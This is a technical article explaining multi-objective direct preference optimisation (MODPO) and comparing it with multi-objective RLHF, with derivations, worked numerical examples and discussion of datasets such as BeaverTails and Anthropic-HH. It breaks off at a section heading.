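# Multi-objective direct preference optimisation compared with multi-objective RLHF

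## Background: several preference objectives, RLHF and DPO

In preference training, developers adjust a language model's responses to fit people's judgements of which responses are better. These judgements often concern several objectives, meaning qualities on which people can compare responses, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or conciseness. Objectives can conflict. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. If one response gives accurate step-by-step instructions and another declines and explains the drug's dangers, someone judging only how well the question is answered will prefer the first, while someone judging only the risk of harm will prefer the second. A developer who wants both qualities has to decide how much each should count, and needs a training method that can apply that decision.

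Two families of methods train language models on several preference objectives. Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) fits a scoring model for each objective, then trains the language model by trial and error to earn a high combined score. Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) and its relatives fit the language model to the recorded judgements with a classification loss, without this trial and error. The two families extend the single-objective methods RLHF and DPO, respectively, and most of the differences between the families already exist between those two methods.

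The conflict between objectives has also been measured. In the Anthropic study *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained scoring models mainly on helpfulness judgements or mainly on harmlessness judgements. Each did much worse than chance on the other objective. A scorer that had learned nothing about harm would be right about half the time, so one that did worse than chance must have tended to give higher scores to the responses that people had marked as harmful. Scoring models trained on both kinds of judgement learned to reward help in ordinary conversations and refusal in harmful ones, and larger models depended less on the exact mixture. The two objectives are therefore compatible on many prompts but conflict on some. Part of the conflict may also come from how the data was gathered, because workers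 steered the harmlessness conversations towards worse and worse responses. Bai and colleagues name this as an obstacle to training for both objectives.

### Preference pairs and reward models

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each has a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better on a given objective. The winning response is usually written $y_w$ and the losing one $y_l$. These labels are noisy. On a large part of the data that Ji and colleagues collected, workers agreed with each other 62% of the time on which response was more helpful and 61% of the time on which was more harmless.

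The Bradley-Terry model turns noisy labels into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends on the gap between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

With a gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. If every pair had the same gap and two workers judged independently, a 62% agreement rate would mean that each worker picked the better response about three times in four, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1.

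The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt therefore changes no preference probability. DPO depends on this property.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to make the observed labels likely:

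$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is small when the model gives the winner a clearly higher score than the loser.

### The objective with a KL penalty

Training a language model solely to maximise a learned reward fails because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their preference data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and evaluated it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, so part of the apparent improvement was not real.

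The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from a frozen starting point, the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it has learned to imitate good example responses. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to response $y$, the goal becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

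The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's responses in the range where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since the model could otherwise settle on a single high-scoring response.

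RLHF and DPO are two ways of solving this one problem.

### Solving it by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect preference pairs after supervised fine-tuning and fit a reward model to them. The language model then generates responses to a stream of prompts, and the reward model scores them. After subtracting the KL penalty from each score, an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. RLHF uses this trial and error because a response is a sequence of discrete word choices, and the training program cannot differentiate the score through them to adjust the parameters directly.

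RLHF usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the model. PPO also trains a value model, or critic, to predict the reward from a partly written response. The update depends on whether the response did better or worse than predicted. A standard PPO run therefore involves the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists newer algorithms that drop the critic, including RLOO and GRPO, which instead estimate the expected reward from the scores of several responses to the same prompt. Complaints from 2023 about RLHF's computing demands usually refer to PPO.

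### Solving it by classification: DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) begins from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, maximising reward minus penalty is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the total is one:

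$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big).$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\|\pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the model being trained, minimising this quantity means minimising the KL divergence. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best model is $\pi^*$.

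Suppose, for example, that the reference model assigns each of two responses a probability of 50%, and that one has a reward higher by 1. The optimal model produces the higher-reward response 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 0.5$, and over 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$, the partition function, is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

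$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Any reward function thus corresponds to an optimal model, and the reward is readable from that model's probabilities, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in quantities that are easy to compute, and fitting it to the labels gives the DPO loss:

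$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. This loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward $h_\theta$ in place of a reward model's score. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with larger updates for pairs that the model orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text can degenerate.

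DPO needs no separate reward model or critic, and no text generation during training. It shares an optimum with RLHF, but the two methods learn from different text. Standard DPO trains offline on a fixed set of responses, whereas RLHF trains online on responses sampled from the model as it learns. (Online DPO, a later variant, applies the DPO loss to fresh samples.) With limited data, standard DPO and RLHF can produce different models.

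Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO-based RLHF on a single objective. In a test on summaries of forum posts, GPT-4, used as the judge, chose the DPO model's summary over a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for the PPO model's. Human raters chose the DPO summary over the PPO one in 58% of direct comparisons. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, they could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the pre-trained model from which they built their DPO model, and they used a different method as a stand-in for PPO. These results are decent evidence that DPO works, but weaker evidence that it beats reinforcement learning done well.

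### From one objective to several

With several objectives, the same pair of responses can have a separate label for each objective. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) writes these labels as $Y_1(z),\dots,Y_K(z)$ for a comparison $z$ and $K$ objectives. In the methamphetamine example, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour different responses.

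RLHF has an easy place to settle the matter. Each objective gets its own reward model $r_k$, and a weight vector $w$, made of non-negative numbers that sum to one, states how much each objective counts. Linear scalarisation merges the rewards into one by taking their weighted sum:

$$r_w(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y).$$

Suppose the instructions score 2 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, and the refusal scores 0 and 2. With equal weights of 0.5, the instructions have a combined score of −1 and the refusal has 1. The instructions score higher only when helpfulness has a weight above 0.75. DPO has nowhere to apply such weights, because it never computes separate rewards to add up and its loss requires a single winner per pair. MODPO and related methods address the problem of how to include the weights.

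Objectives with equal weights can have unequal influence. Differences in Bradley-Terry reward measure how predictable people's choices are, so an objective on which annotators agree strongly tends to produce larger differences and therefore to have more influence at the same weight.

Since different users want different balances, the aim is usually to train a collection of models, and comparing collections requires the idea of dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable models that no other attainable model dominates, so for a model on the front, a gain on one objective means a loss on another. The scores below are invented.

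| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | On the front |
| B | 6 | 7 | On the front |
| C | 6 | 5 | Dominated by B |
| D | 3 | 6 | Dominated by B |

Model C is as helpful as B but less harmless. Model D is more harmless than A, so A does not dominate it, but B is better than D on both qualities. The choice between A and B depends on how the two qualities are weighted. At equal weights B scores 6.5 and A scores 5.5, but A scores higher once helpfulness has a weight above two thirds. A and C tie at equal weights, although nobody who cares about both qualities has a reason to choose C when B is available. A single weighted score therefore does not show which models are on the front.

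A weakness of the weighted sum is that it can increase even when one objective gets much worse. In the same example, with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, moving from B to A raises the total from 6.2 to 7.0 but lowers harmlessness from 7 to 3. *MINT* (2026) describes this as a recurring difficulty across most multi-objective methods, including MORLHF and MODPO. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) constructs a small artificial problem in which existing methods fail to reach the Pareto front.

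### The basic MORLHF recipe

MORLHF puts the weighted reward into the penalised objective and otherwise leaves RLHF unchanged:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{k} w_k r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

To train a language model on several objectives with RLHF, the developer fits one reward model per objective, fixes a weight vector, and runs reinforcement learning to the end. To get a different balance, the developer changes the weights and repeats the run from the original language model, reusing the reward models. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this method in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, with reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. They gave the relevance reward after each part of a sentence, the accuracy reward after each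 sentence, and the completeness reward at the end of the text. Changing the weights gave models with recognisably different behaviour.

Training a separate model for each weight vector takes more runs as objectives are added or the weights are spaced more finely. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MODPO, covered two objectives with six weight vectors in one experiment. Three objectives give ten combinations with weights in steps of one third, and 21 in steps of one fifth. MODPO, too, produces a separate model for each weight vector, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out. Together, the models trace what Zhou and colleagues call an empirical front, an approximation to the true Pareto front, which nobody can observe for a real language model.

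### The recurring datasets

BeaverTails contains 361,903 comparisons of responses to questions meant to provoke harmful answers, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same responses. Anthropic-HH, the dataset of Bai and colleagues, uses different conversations for the two objectives, so each pair has only one label. Its core part contains 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The BeaverTails labels therefore show directly where the two objectives conflict, whereas conflicts in Anthropic-HH have to be inferred.

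*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) filtered the Reddit TL;DR summarisation dataset to 123,169 forum posts, each with a short summary by its poster. According to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the preference data built on this dataset contains 92,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each comparison records one overall preference, so any further objective must come from another source. QA-Feedback, built by Wu and colleagues, has 3,853 training questions that a model must answer from supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant, false and missing material in the answers, and compared whole answers in a separate task.

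### What a comparison has to measure

Claims that one route is "better" mix up four different things.

Comparing the quality of the trade-offs means comparing where the two methods' fronts lie. A fair test trains both methods from the same reference model on the same data at the same weight vectors, and uses one judge to score all the resulting models on every objective. One method is better if its models dominate the other's. If the fronts cross, each is better over part of the range. The comparison should also include KL divergence, because a slightly higher reward does not justify moving the model much further from the reference. The choice of judge matters too. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, favoured long and repetitive summaries more than people did.

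A method is stable if runs that differ only in their random seed end with similar scores, moderate changes to $\beta$ or the learning rate do not ruin the result, and training does not collapse. Collapse can mean degenerate text, or scores that rise on the reward model used in training but not on an independent one. A smooth loss curve from a single run is weak evidence of stability.

A method's cost is the price of its computing time and labels. The computing time is the time for one model multiplied by the number of models needed, plus the time to fit any reward models. Peak memory is a separate measure because it limits who can run the method.

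Steerability is how far, how smoothly and how reliably a model's behaviour follows a change in the weight vector. To test it, one changes the weights in even steps and checks whether each score moves in the expected direction, whether it changes by a similar amount at each step, and how much it differs between the extreme weights. It also matters whether a new weight vector requires a new training run.

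### Four positions

Zhou and colleagues' method, MODPO, adds weights and a margin from the other objectives' rewards to the DPO loss. They argue that reinforcement learning is unnecessary because MODPO has the same optimal solutions as MORLHF and is easier to train. Advocates of online training argue that a model learns better from its own current responses than from a fixed collection, whether through MORLHF or an online form of DPO such as MO-ODPO. Critics of linear scalarisation, whose main method is RACO, argue that a plain weighted sum handles conflicts between objectives badly and that training should combine the objectives in another way. Others prefer to choose the weights after training. They propose a single model that takes the weights as an input, an average of separately trained models, or Multi-Action-Head DPO, which gives each objective its own output layer on a shared model.

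## The case for doing without reinforcement learning: MODPO

Zhou and colleagues claim that MODPO reaches MORLHF's optimum without reinforcement learning. They base this claim on DPO's formula for the best model under a KL penalty, which holds for any reward, including a weighted sum of rewards. A developer can therefore train a language model so that its probabilities express the weighted sum. Preference pairs for one objective provide the labels, and learned scores for the other objectives enter the loss as a fixed correction.

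Zhou and colleagues' pseudocode for MODPO adds only two lines to a DPO implementation, and training still needs no critic or generated text. Apart from settings common to all the methods they tested, MODPO needed only $\beta$, whereas MORLHF needed $\beta$ and five PPO settings, such as the clipping range and the weight of the critic's loss. In their experiments, MODPO mostly matched or beat MORLHF's fronts in less than a third of the GPU time. Even equal results would be reason enough to choose MODPO if the two methods share an optimum, because MODPO is much simpler to run.

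### Deriving the loss

Suppose there are $K$ objectives with true rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and the developer has preference pairs for objective $k$. As before, $r_w$ is the weighted sum of the rewards. Let $\pi_w$ be the model that maximises $r_w$ minus the KL penalty. DPO's formula for reading a reward from its optimal model applies to $r_w$ without any change:

$$r_w(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_w(x).$$

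Nobody has labels for $r_w$, because annotators compared the responses on objective $k$ alone. Their choices follow

$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

To connect the two equations, split the weighted sum into $w_k r_k$ and everything else, solve for $r_k$, and insert the formula for $r_w$:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_w(x) - \sum_{j\neq k} w_j r_j(x,y)\Big].$$

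This expresses the reward behind the labels in terms of the model that the developer wants. Substituting it into the preference probability leaves only differences between the two responses. The partition function $Z_w(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels, as it does in DPO:

$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\Delta_w - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\big[r_j(x,y_1)-r_j(x,y_2)\big]\Big),$$

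$$\text{where}\quad \Delta_w = \log\frac{\pi_w(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

$\Delta_w$ is the log-ratio difference. It is positive when the model gives $y_1$ a higher probability relative to $y_2$ than the reference model does.

Two replacements make this usable. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of $\pi_w$, and learned rewards $\hat r_j$ take the place of the true rewards for the other objectives. Fitting the resulting probability to the labels in the dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$ gives the MODPO loss:

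$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\Delta_\theta - m\Big)\Big], \qquad m = \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\big[\hat r_j(x,y_w)-\hat r_j(x,y_l)\big].$$

The $w$ in $y_w$ stands for "winner", not the weights. The term $m$ is called the margin, and the models that supply $\hat r_j$ are called margin reward models. When objective $k$ has all the weight, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

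Other DPO variants also use a margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes them in the general form $\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma_0)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and loser, and $\gamma_0$ is the target that $r_w - r_l$ should exceed. In MODPO, the margin comes from the other objectives, so it differs from pair to pair and is negative whenever the labelled winner does worse on them.

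### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, annotators tend to find the first of two responses to a prompt more helpful, but the harmlessness model scores it 2 points lower than the second. Training uses the helpfulness labels, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 0.5 for each objective.

At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so the log-ratio difference is 0. The margin is $(1/0.5)\times 0.5\times(-2) = -2$. The logit (the number inside the sigmoid) is $0-(-2) = 2$. If the label favours the first response, the loss is $-\log\sigma(2) = 0.127$. In plain DPO, the logit would be 0 and the loss 0.693.

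A logit of 2 is a prediction that 88% of annotators will find the first response more helpful. The prediction is this high because the untrained model treats the two responses just as the reference does. Under equal weights, that would be right only if the first response's advantage in helpfulness exactly made up for its 2-point deficit in harmlessness.

Now suppose that the true helpfulness gap is only 1, so that 73% of annotators prefer the first response. The loss is lowest when the logit matches the true gap:

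$$\frac{0.1}{0.5}\,\Delta_\theta + 2 = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta_\theta = -5.$$

The weighted reward gives the same answer. The first response's total minus the second's is $0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times(-2) = -0.5$, and dividing by $\beta$ gives −5. Training therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the safer response by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model found the two equally likely, the trained model would choose the safer one more than 99% of the time.

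Although most labels favour the first response, together they lower its probability because each label for the second response produces a larger update. Each label for the first raises the logit with a strength of 0.12, the gap between certainty and the predicted 88%, while each label for the second lowers it with a strength of 0.88. Out of 100 annotators, 73 would raise the logit by a total of about 9, and 27 would lower it by a total of about 24. The two totals balance only when the logit has fallen to 1.

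The following figures for the same pair show how the outcome depends on the weight given to helpfulness. The starting loss is for a label that favours the more helpful response.

| Weight on helpfulness | Margin | Starting logit | Starting loss | Optimal log-ratio difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | +10 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | +4 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 0.127 | −5 |
| 0.1 | −18 | 18 | 0.00000002 | −17 |

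The optimal difference changes sign at a weight of two thirds, where a helpfulness gap of 1 exactly offsets a harmlessness gap of 2.

### Small weights and a weight of zero

With a helpfulness weight of 0.1, the harmlessness gap counts nine times as much as the helpfulness gap, and the margin grows from −2 to −18. The combined reward gap is $0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times(-2) = -1.7$, which gives an optimal log-ratio difference of −17, but training approaches this optimum unevenly. At the start, a label for the more helpful response has almost no loss and so almost no effect on the model. If the labelled winner were instead 2 points safer than the loser, the margin would be +18 and the loss 18. Early updates therefore come almost entirely from pairs whose labelled winner is also the safer response, and the helpfulness labels have their proper effect only after the model has learned most of the margin.

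Although MODPO divides by a small weight, its optimum is no more sensitive to errors in the margin reward model than MORLHF's. If that model's estimate of the harmlessness gap is off by 0.5, the optimal log-ratio difference at this weight shifts by $0.9\times 0.5/0.1 = 4.5$ with either method.

The loss is undefined at a weight of 0. Rewriting the formula would not help, because helpfulness labels carry no information about a model that should ignore helpfulness. In the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues handled this weight by using the language model they had already trained on harmlessness alone in the first stage. For question answering, their smallest weight on overall preference was 0.1.

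### Why the optima coincide, and under what conditions

Subtracting a fixed margin inside the loss might conceivably prevent the model from representing some preferences. Zhou and colleagues' central proposition rules this out. For any function $g(x,y)$ and any reward $r$, there is a model $\pi$ for which

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) - g(x,y) + \text{a term depending only on } x.$$

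To prove this, we treat $r+g$ as a single reward, use DPO's formula to write it in terms of its optimal model, and move $g$ to the other side. The leftover term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect any preference. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/w_k$, and $g$ with the weighted rewards of the other objectives divided by $w_k$, gives the expression inside the MODPO loss.

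A model trained with the MODPO loss can thus fit any set of Bradley-Terry preferences on objective $k$. If it fits them exactly and the margin rewards are correct, adding the margin back shows that the model's implicit reward equals $r_w$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because the model's probabilities must sum to one, the only model with such an implicit reward is $\pi_w$.

The equivalence depends on several assumptions:

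- The labels for objective $k$ follow the Bradley-Terry model, with every preference probability strictly between 0 and 1. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this condition guarantees that a finite optimal reward exists.
- The margin reward models give the true rewards for the other objectives, on the intended scale. Doubling every harmlessness score has the same effect on the margin as doubling the harmlessness weight.
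- The language model is flexible enough to represent the optimum. The match between rewards and models in *Explicit Preference Optimization* requires an unconstrained model.
- The pairs are numerous enough, and cover enough of the possible responses, to determine the reward gaps.
- Training reaches the lowest point of the loss.
- The weight on objective $k$ is above zero, and a weighted sum is the right way to combine the objectives. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may not add up linearly.

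MORLHF needs many of these too, since it also fits reward models to noisy labels and assumes a weighted sum. For the single-objective case, *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that DPO gives the same model as fitting a reward and then optimising a model against it, provided that the reward loss has a minimum. But we can infer little from this shared optimum about how either method performs with a real dataset. According to *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), existing analyses of DPO show only that the loss has minimisers, not that the resulting model is optimal or how much data it takes to find a good one.

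Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further and dispute the equivalence itself. They claim that DPO shares RLHF's objective only if the RLHF optimum gives each preferred response a higher probability than its rival. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rival. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 22,000, which is not enough if the reference model's odds against it are 100,000 to one. In such cases, they argue, DPO only improves the preferred response's position relative to the reference model. Its updates also weaken as it does so, and the loss can therefore fall while the model still prefers the rival.

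The claim about different objectives is overstated. If annotators disagree at the rate that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, DPO's loss is lowest at exactly the log-ratio difference that is optimal for RLHF, whichever response that favours. Yang and colleagues accept that in these cases the RLHF optimum also favours the losing response. Their proof assumes that a larger gap always lowers the DPO loss, which is true only if every label for a pair favours the same response. In the worked example above, the model should disagree with most of the labels it trains on, because the safer answer has the higher weighted reward.

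Their argument does reveal a practical weakness, since most datasets have only one label per pair. If the pair in the example appears once, with the more helpful response marked as the winner, each pass over it raises the log-ratio difference, away from the correct value of −5. The model can reach the correct value only by generalising across many similar pairs with labels in both directions. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues made this impossible to test by replacing the human labels with synthetic ones that always favoured the response an existing reward model scored higher. Noise-free labels have no best-fitting finite reward, so the conditions of the equivalence proof did not hold. The reward models for MORLHF learned from the same labels, so the comparison was still fair, but it could not confirm that the two methods' optima coincide.

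### The two training stages

In the first stage, the developer trains a margin reward model for every objective except $k$. In the second, the developer chooses a weight vector and trains a language model with the MODPO loss on the pairs for objective $k$. The developer repeats the second stage for each additional weight vector. The margin reward models do not depend on the weights, so the developer can reuse them for every run or take them from a public source.

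For the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. The reference model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions, which had also generated the responses in the dataset. They trained the margin reward model on the harmlessness labels and the language models on the helpfulness labels. Each training run lasted three epochs, or passes over the data, and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

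For question answering, Zhou and colleagues skipped the first stage and used Wu and colleagues' published reward models to supply the margin, while the pairs recorded overall preference. The relevance and accuracy models give +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence. Zhou and colleagues added these scores into one number per response, which discards information about where an error occurred. They used the summed scores for MORLHF as well to keep the comparison fair, and left the use of part-level scores in MODPO to future work.

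A margin reward can be computed without a trained network. Zhou and colleagues' published code includes a summarisation example that balances human preference against response length, which a program can count.

### Choosing the margin reward model

A developer with preference pairs for both objectives has to choose which objective supplies the margin and whether the margin reward model is explicit or implicit. An explicit model is a conventional reward model built on the reference model. An implicit model is a second language model, trained with DPO on the margin objective, whose implicit reward is used as the score.

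With two objectives, the implicit form simplifies the loss. If $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ is the log-ratio difference of the harmlessness model, the logit becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[\Delta_\theta - (1-w_k)\,\Delta_{\text{harm}}\big].$$

In the worked example, a harmlessness gap of −2 gives $\Delta_{\text{harm}} = -20$, and half of that is −10. The helpfulness gap contributes $0.5\times 1/0.1 = +5$, so the total is again −5.

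The implicit form also saves a training run, because the margin reward model serves as the language model for a helpfulness weight of 0. In the safety experiments, only five of the six models therefore needed second-stage training.

Zhou and colleagues compared three designs using the synthetic labels: an implicit harmlessness margin, an implicit helpfulness margin and an explicit harmlessness margin. None of the resulting fronts dominated the others. This agrees with the derivation, in which the optimum does not depend on which objective the labels cover. But the test used only one dataset and one base model, and left out an explicit helpfulness margin. The choice of labelled objective may still matter near the ends of the weight range, where a small weight on that objective makes the margin very large.

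### Objectives without preference pairs

MODPO requires at least one dataset of preference pairs, but some objectives have only scores, such as a count of factual errors. To work around this, Zhou and colleagues take pairs of responses, choose each winner at random, and treat these labels as preferences on a dummy objective. The margin then represents all the real objectives.

Random labels favour each response half the time, so the loss is lowest when the logit is zero:

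$$\frac{1}{w_k}\Big(\beta\Delta_\theta - \sum_{j\neq k}w_j\big[\hat r_j(x,y_1)-\hat r_j(x,y_2)\big]\Big) = 0.$$

The dummy objective's weight $w_k$ drops out of the solution, leaving exactly the optimal model for the real objectives. For example, if one response has a combined score 0.8 higher than the other and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal log-ratio difference is 8, regardless of the labels. The same approach can handle a weight of 0 on an objective that has preference pairs, as long as the other objectives have learned rewards.

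Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on question answering with three objectives: relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. They randomised the labels in the preference data, used all three reward models for the margin, and obtained a better Pareto front than MORLHF. They then found that a model could improve both accuracy and completeness by copying the supplied passages, so the task risked having only two distinct objectives. In a second experiment, they replaced completeness with overall preference and used the real labels.

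With random labels, all the information comes from the reward models, and the preference data supplies only the text they score. The method then amounts to training a language model on reward differences. It still avoids reinforcement learning, but the result depends entirely on the quality of the scores.

### DPO loss weighting

There is a simpler way to extend DPO to several objectives: compute an ordinary DPO loss for each and add them up. With two datasets this gives

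$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LW}} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_1) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_2).$$

This method, DPO loss weighting, needs preference pairs for every objective but no margin reward model and no first stage. Its optimum differs from that of a weighted sum of rewards because it averages the probabilities that annotators prefer a response, whereas MORLHF and MODPO average the rewards, and the sigmoid that relates rewards to probabilities is nonlinear.

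The worked example shows the difference. Suppose the pair has both kinds of label, with a helpfulness gap of 1 and a harmlessness gap of −2. The first response wins 73% of the helpfulness comparisons and 12% of the harmlessness comparisons. At equal weights, loss weighting fits a single preference probability of about 43%, which corresponds to a log-ratio difference of −3 instead of −5. The discrepancy grows as the first response becomes more harmful:

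| Harmlessness gap | MORLHF and MODPO optimum | DPO loss weighting optimum |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −5 | −3.0 |
| −4 | −15 | −5.1 |
| −6 | −25 | −5.5 |

Once nearly all annotators agree that a response is more harmful, making it even more harmful hardly changes the preference probability. Under loss weighting, the log-ratio difference in this example therefore cannot fall much below −5.5, however large the harmlessness gap. With unequal weights, the two methods can even favour different responses. For a helpfulness weight of 0.6, a helpfulness gap of 2 and a harmlessness gap of −6, the MODPO optimum is −12, a shift towards the safer response, while the loss-weighting optimum is +1.2, a shift towards the more harmful one.

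In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) analyse the same problem for groups of users who disagree. Their mathematics also applies to multiple objectives if each objective's weight replaces a group's share of the population. They prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not itself a Bradley-Terry model. DPO on the pooled labels ranks responses by how often they would beat a randomly drawn alternative, adjusted for the reference model. That ranking can differ from a ranking by average reward. In one of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours the medium length. The ranking also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains, and more data does not remove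 this dependence.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that a weighted sum of DPO losses over several reference models, instead of several objectives, does not come from any RLHF objective with a KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO outperformed loss weighting in their synthetic test, and attributed part of the gap to loss weighting having to learn from two noisy sets of labels at once. The two methods also have different optima, which is a more basic reason to expect different fronts.

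Shirali and colleagues also show how hard it is to reach the average reward using labels alone. When every group has labelled every pair, a DPO-like loss can lead to the right model, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the remaining pairs and still be correct in the limit of unlimited data. They instead train a separate reward model for each group. MODPO similarly uses a reward model for every objective except the one that supplies the labels. With two objectives, a developer who switches from MORLHF to MODPO therefore still has to train or borrow one reward model, rather than two.

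## The case for learning from the model's own samples

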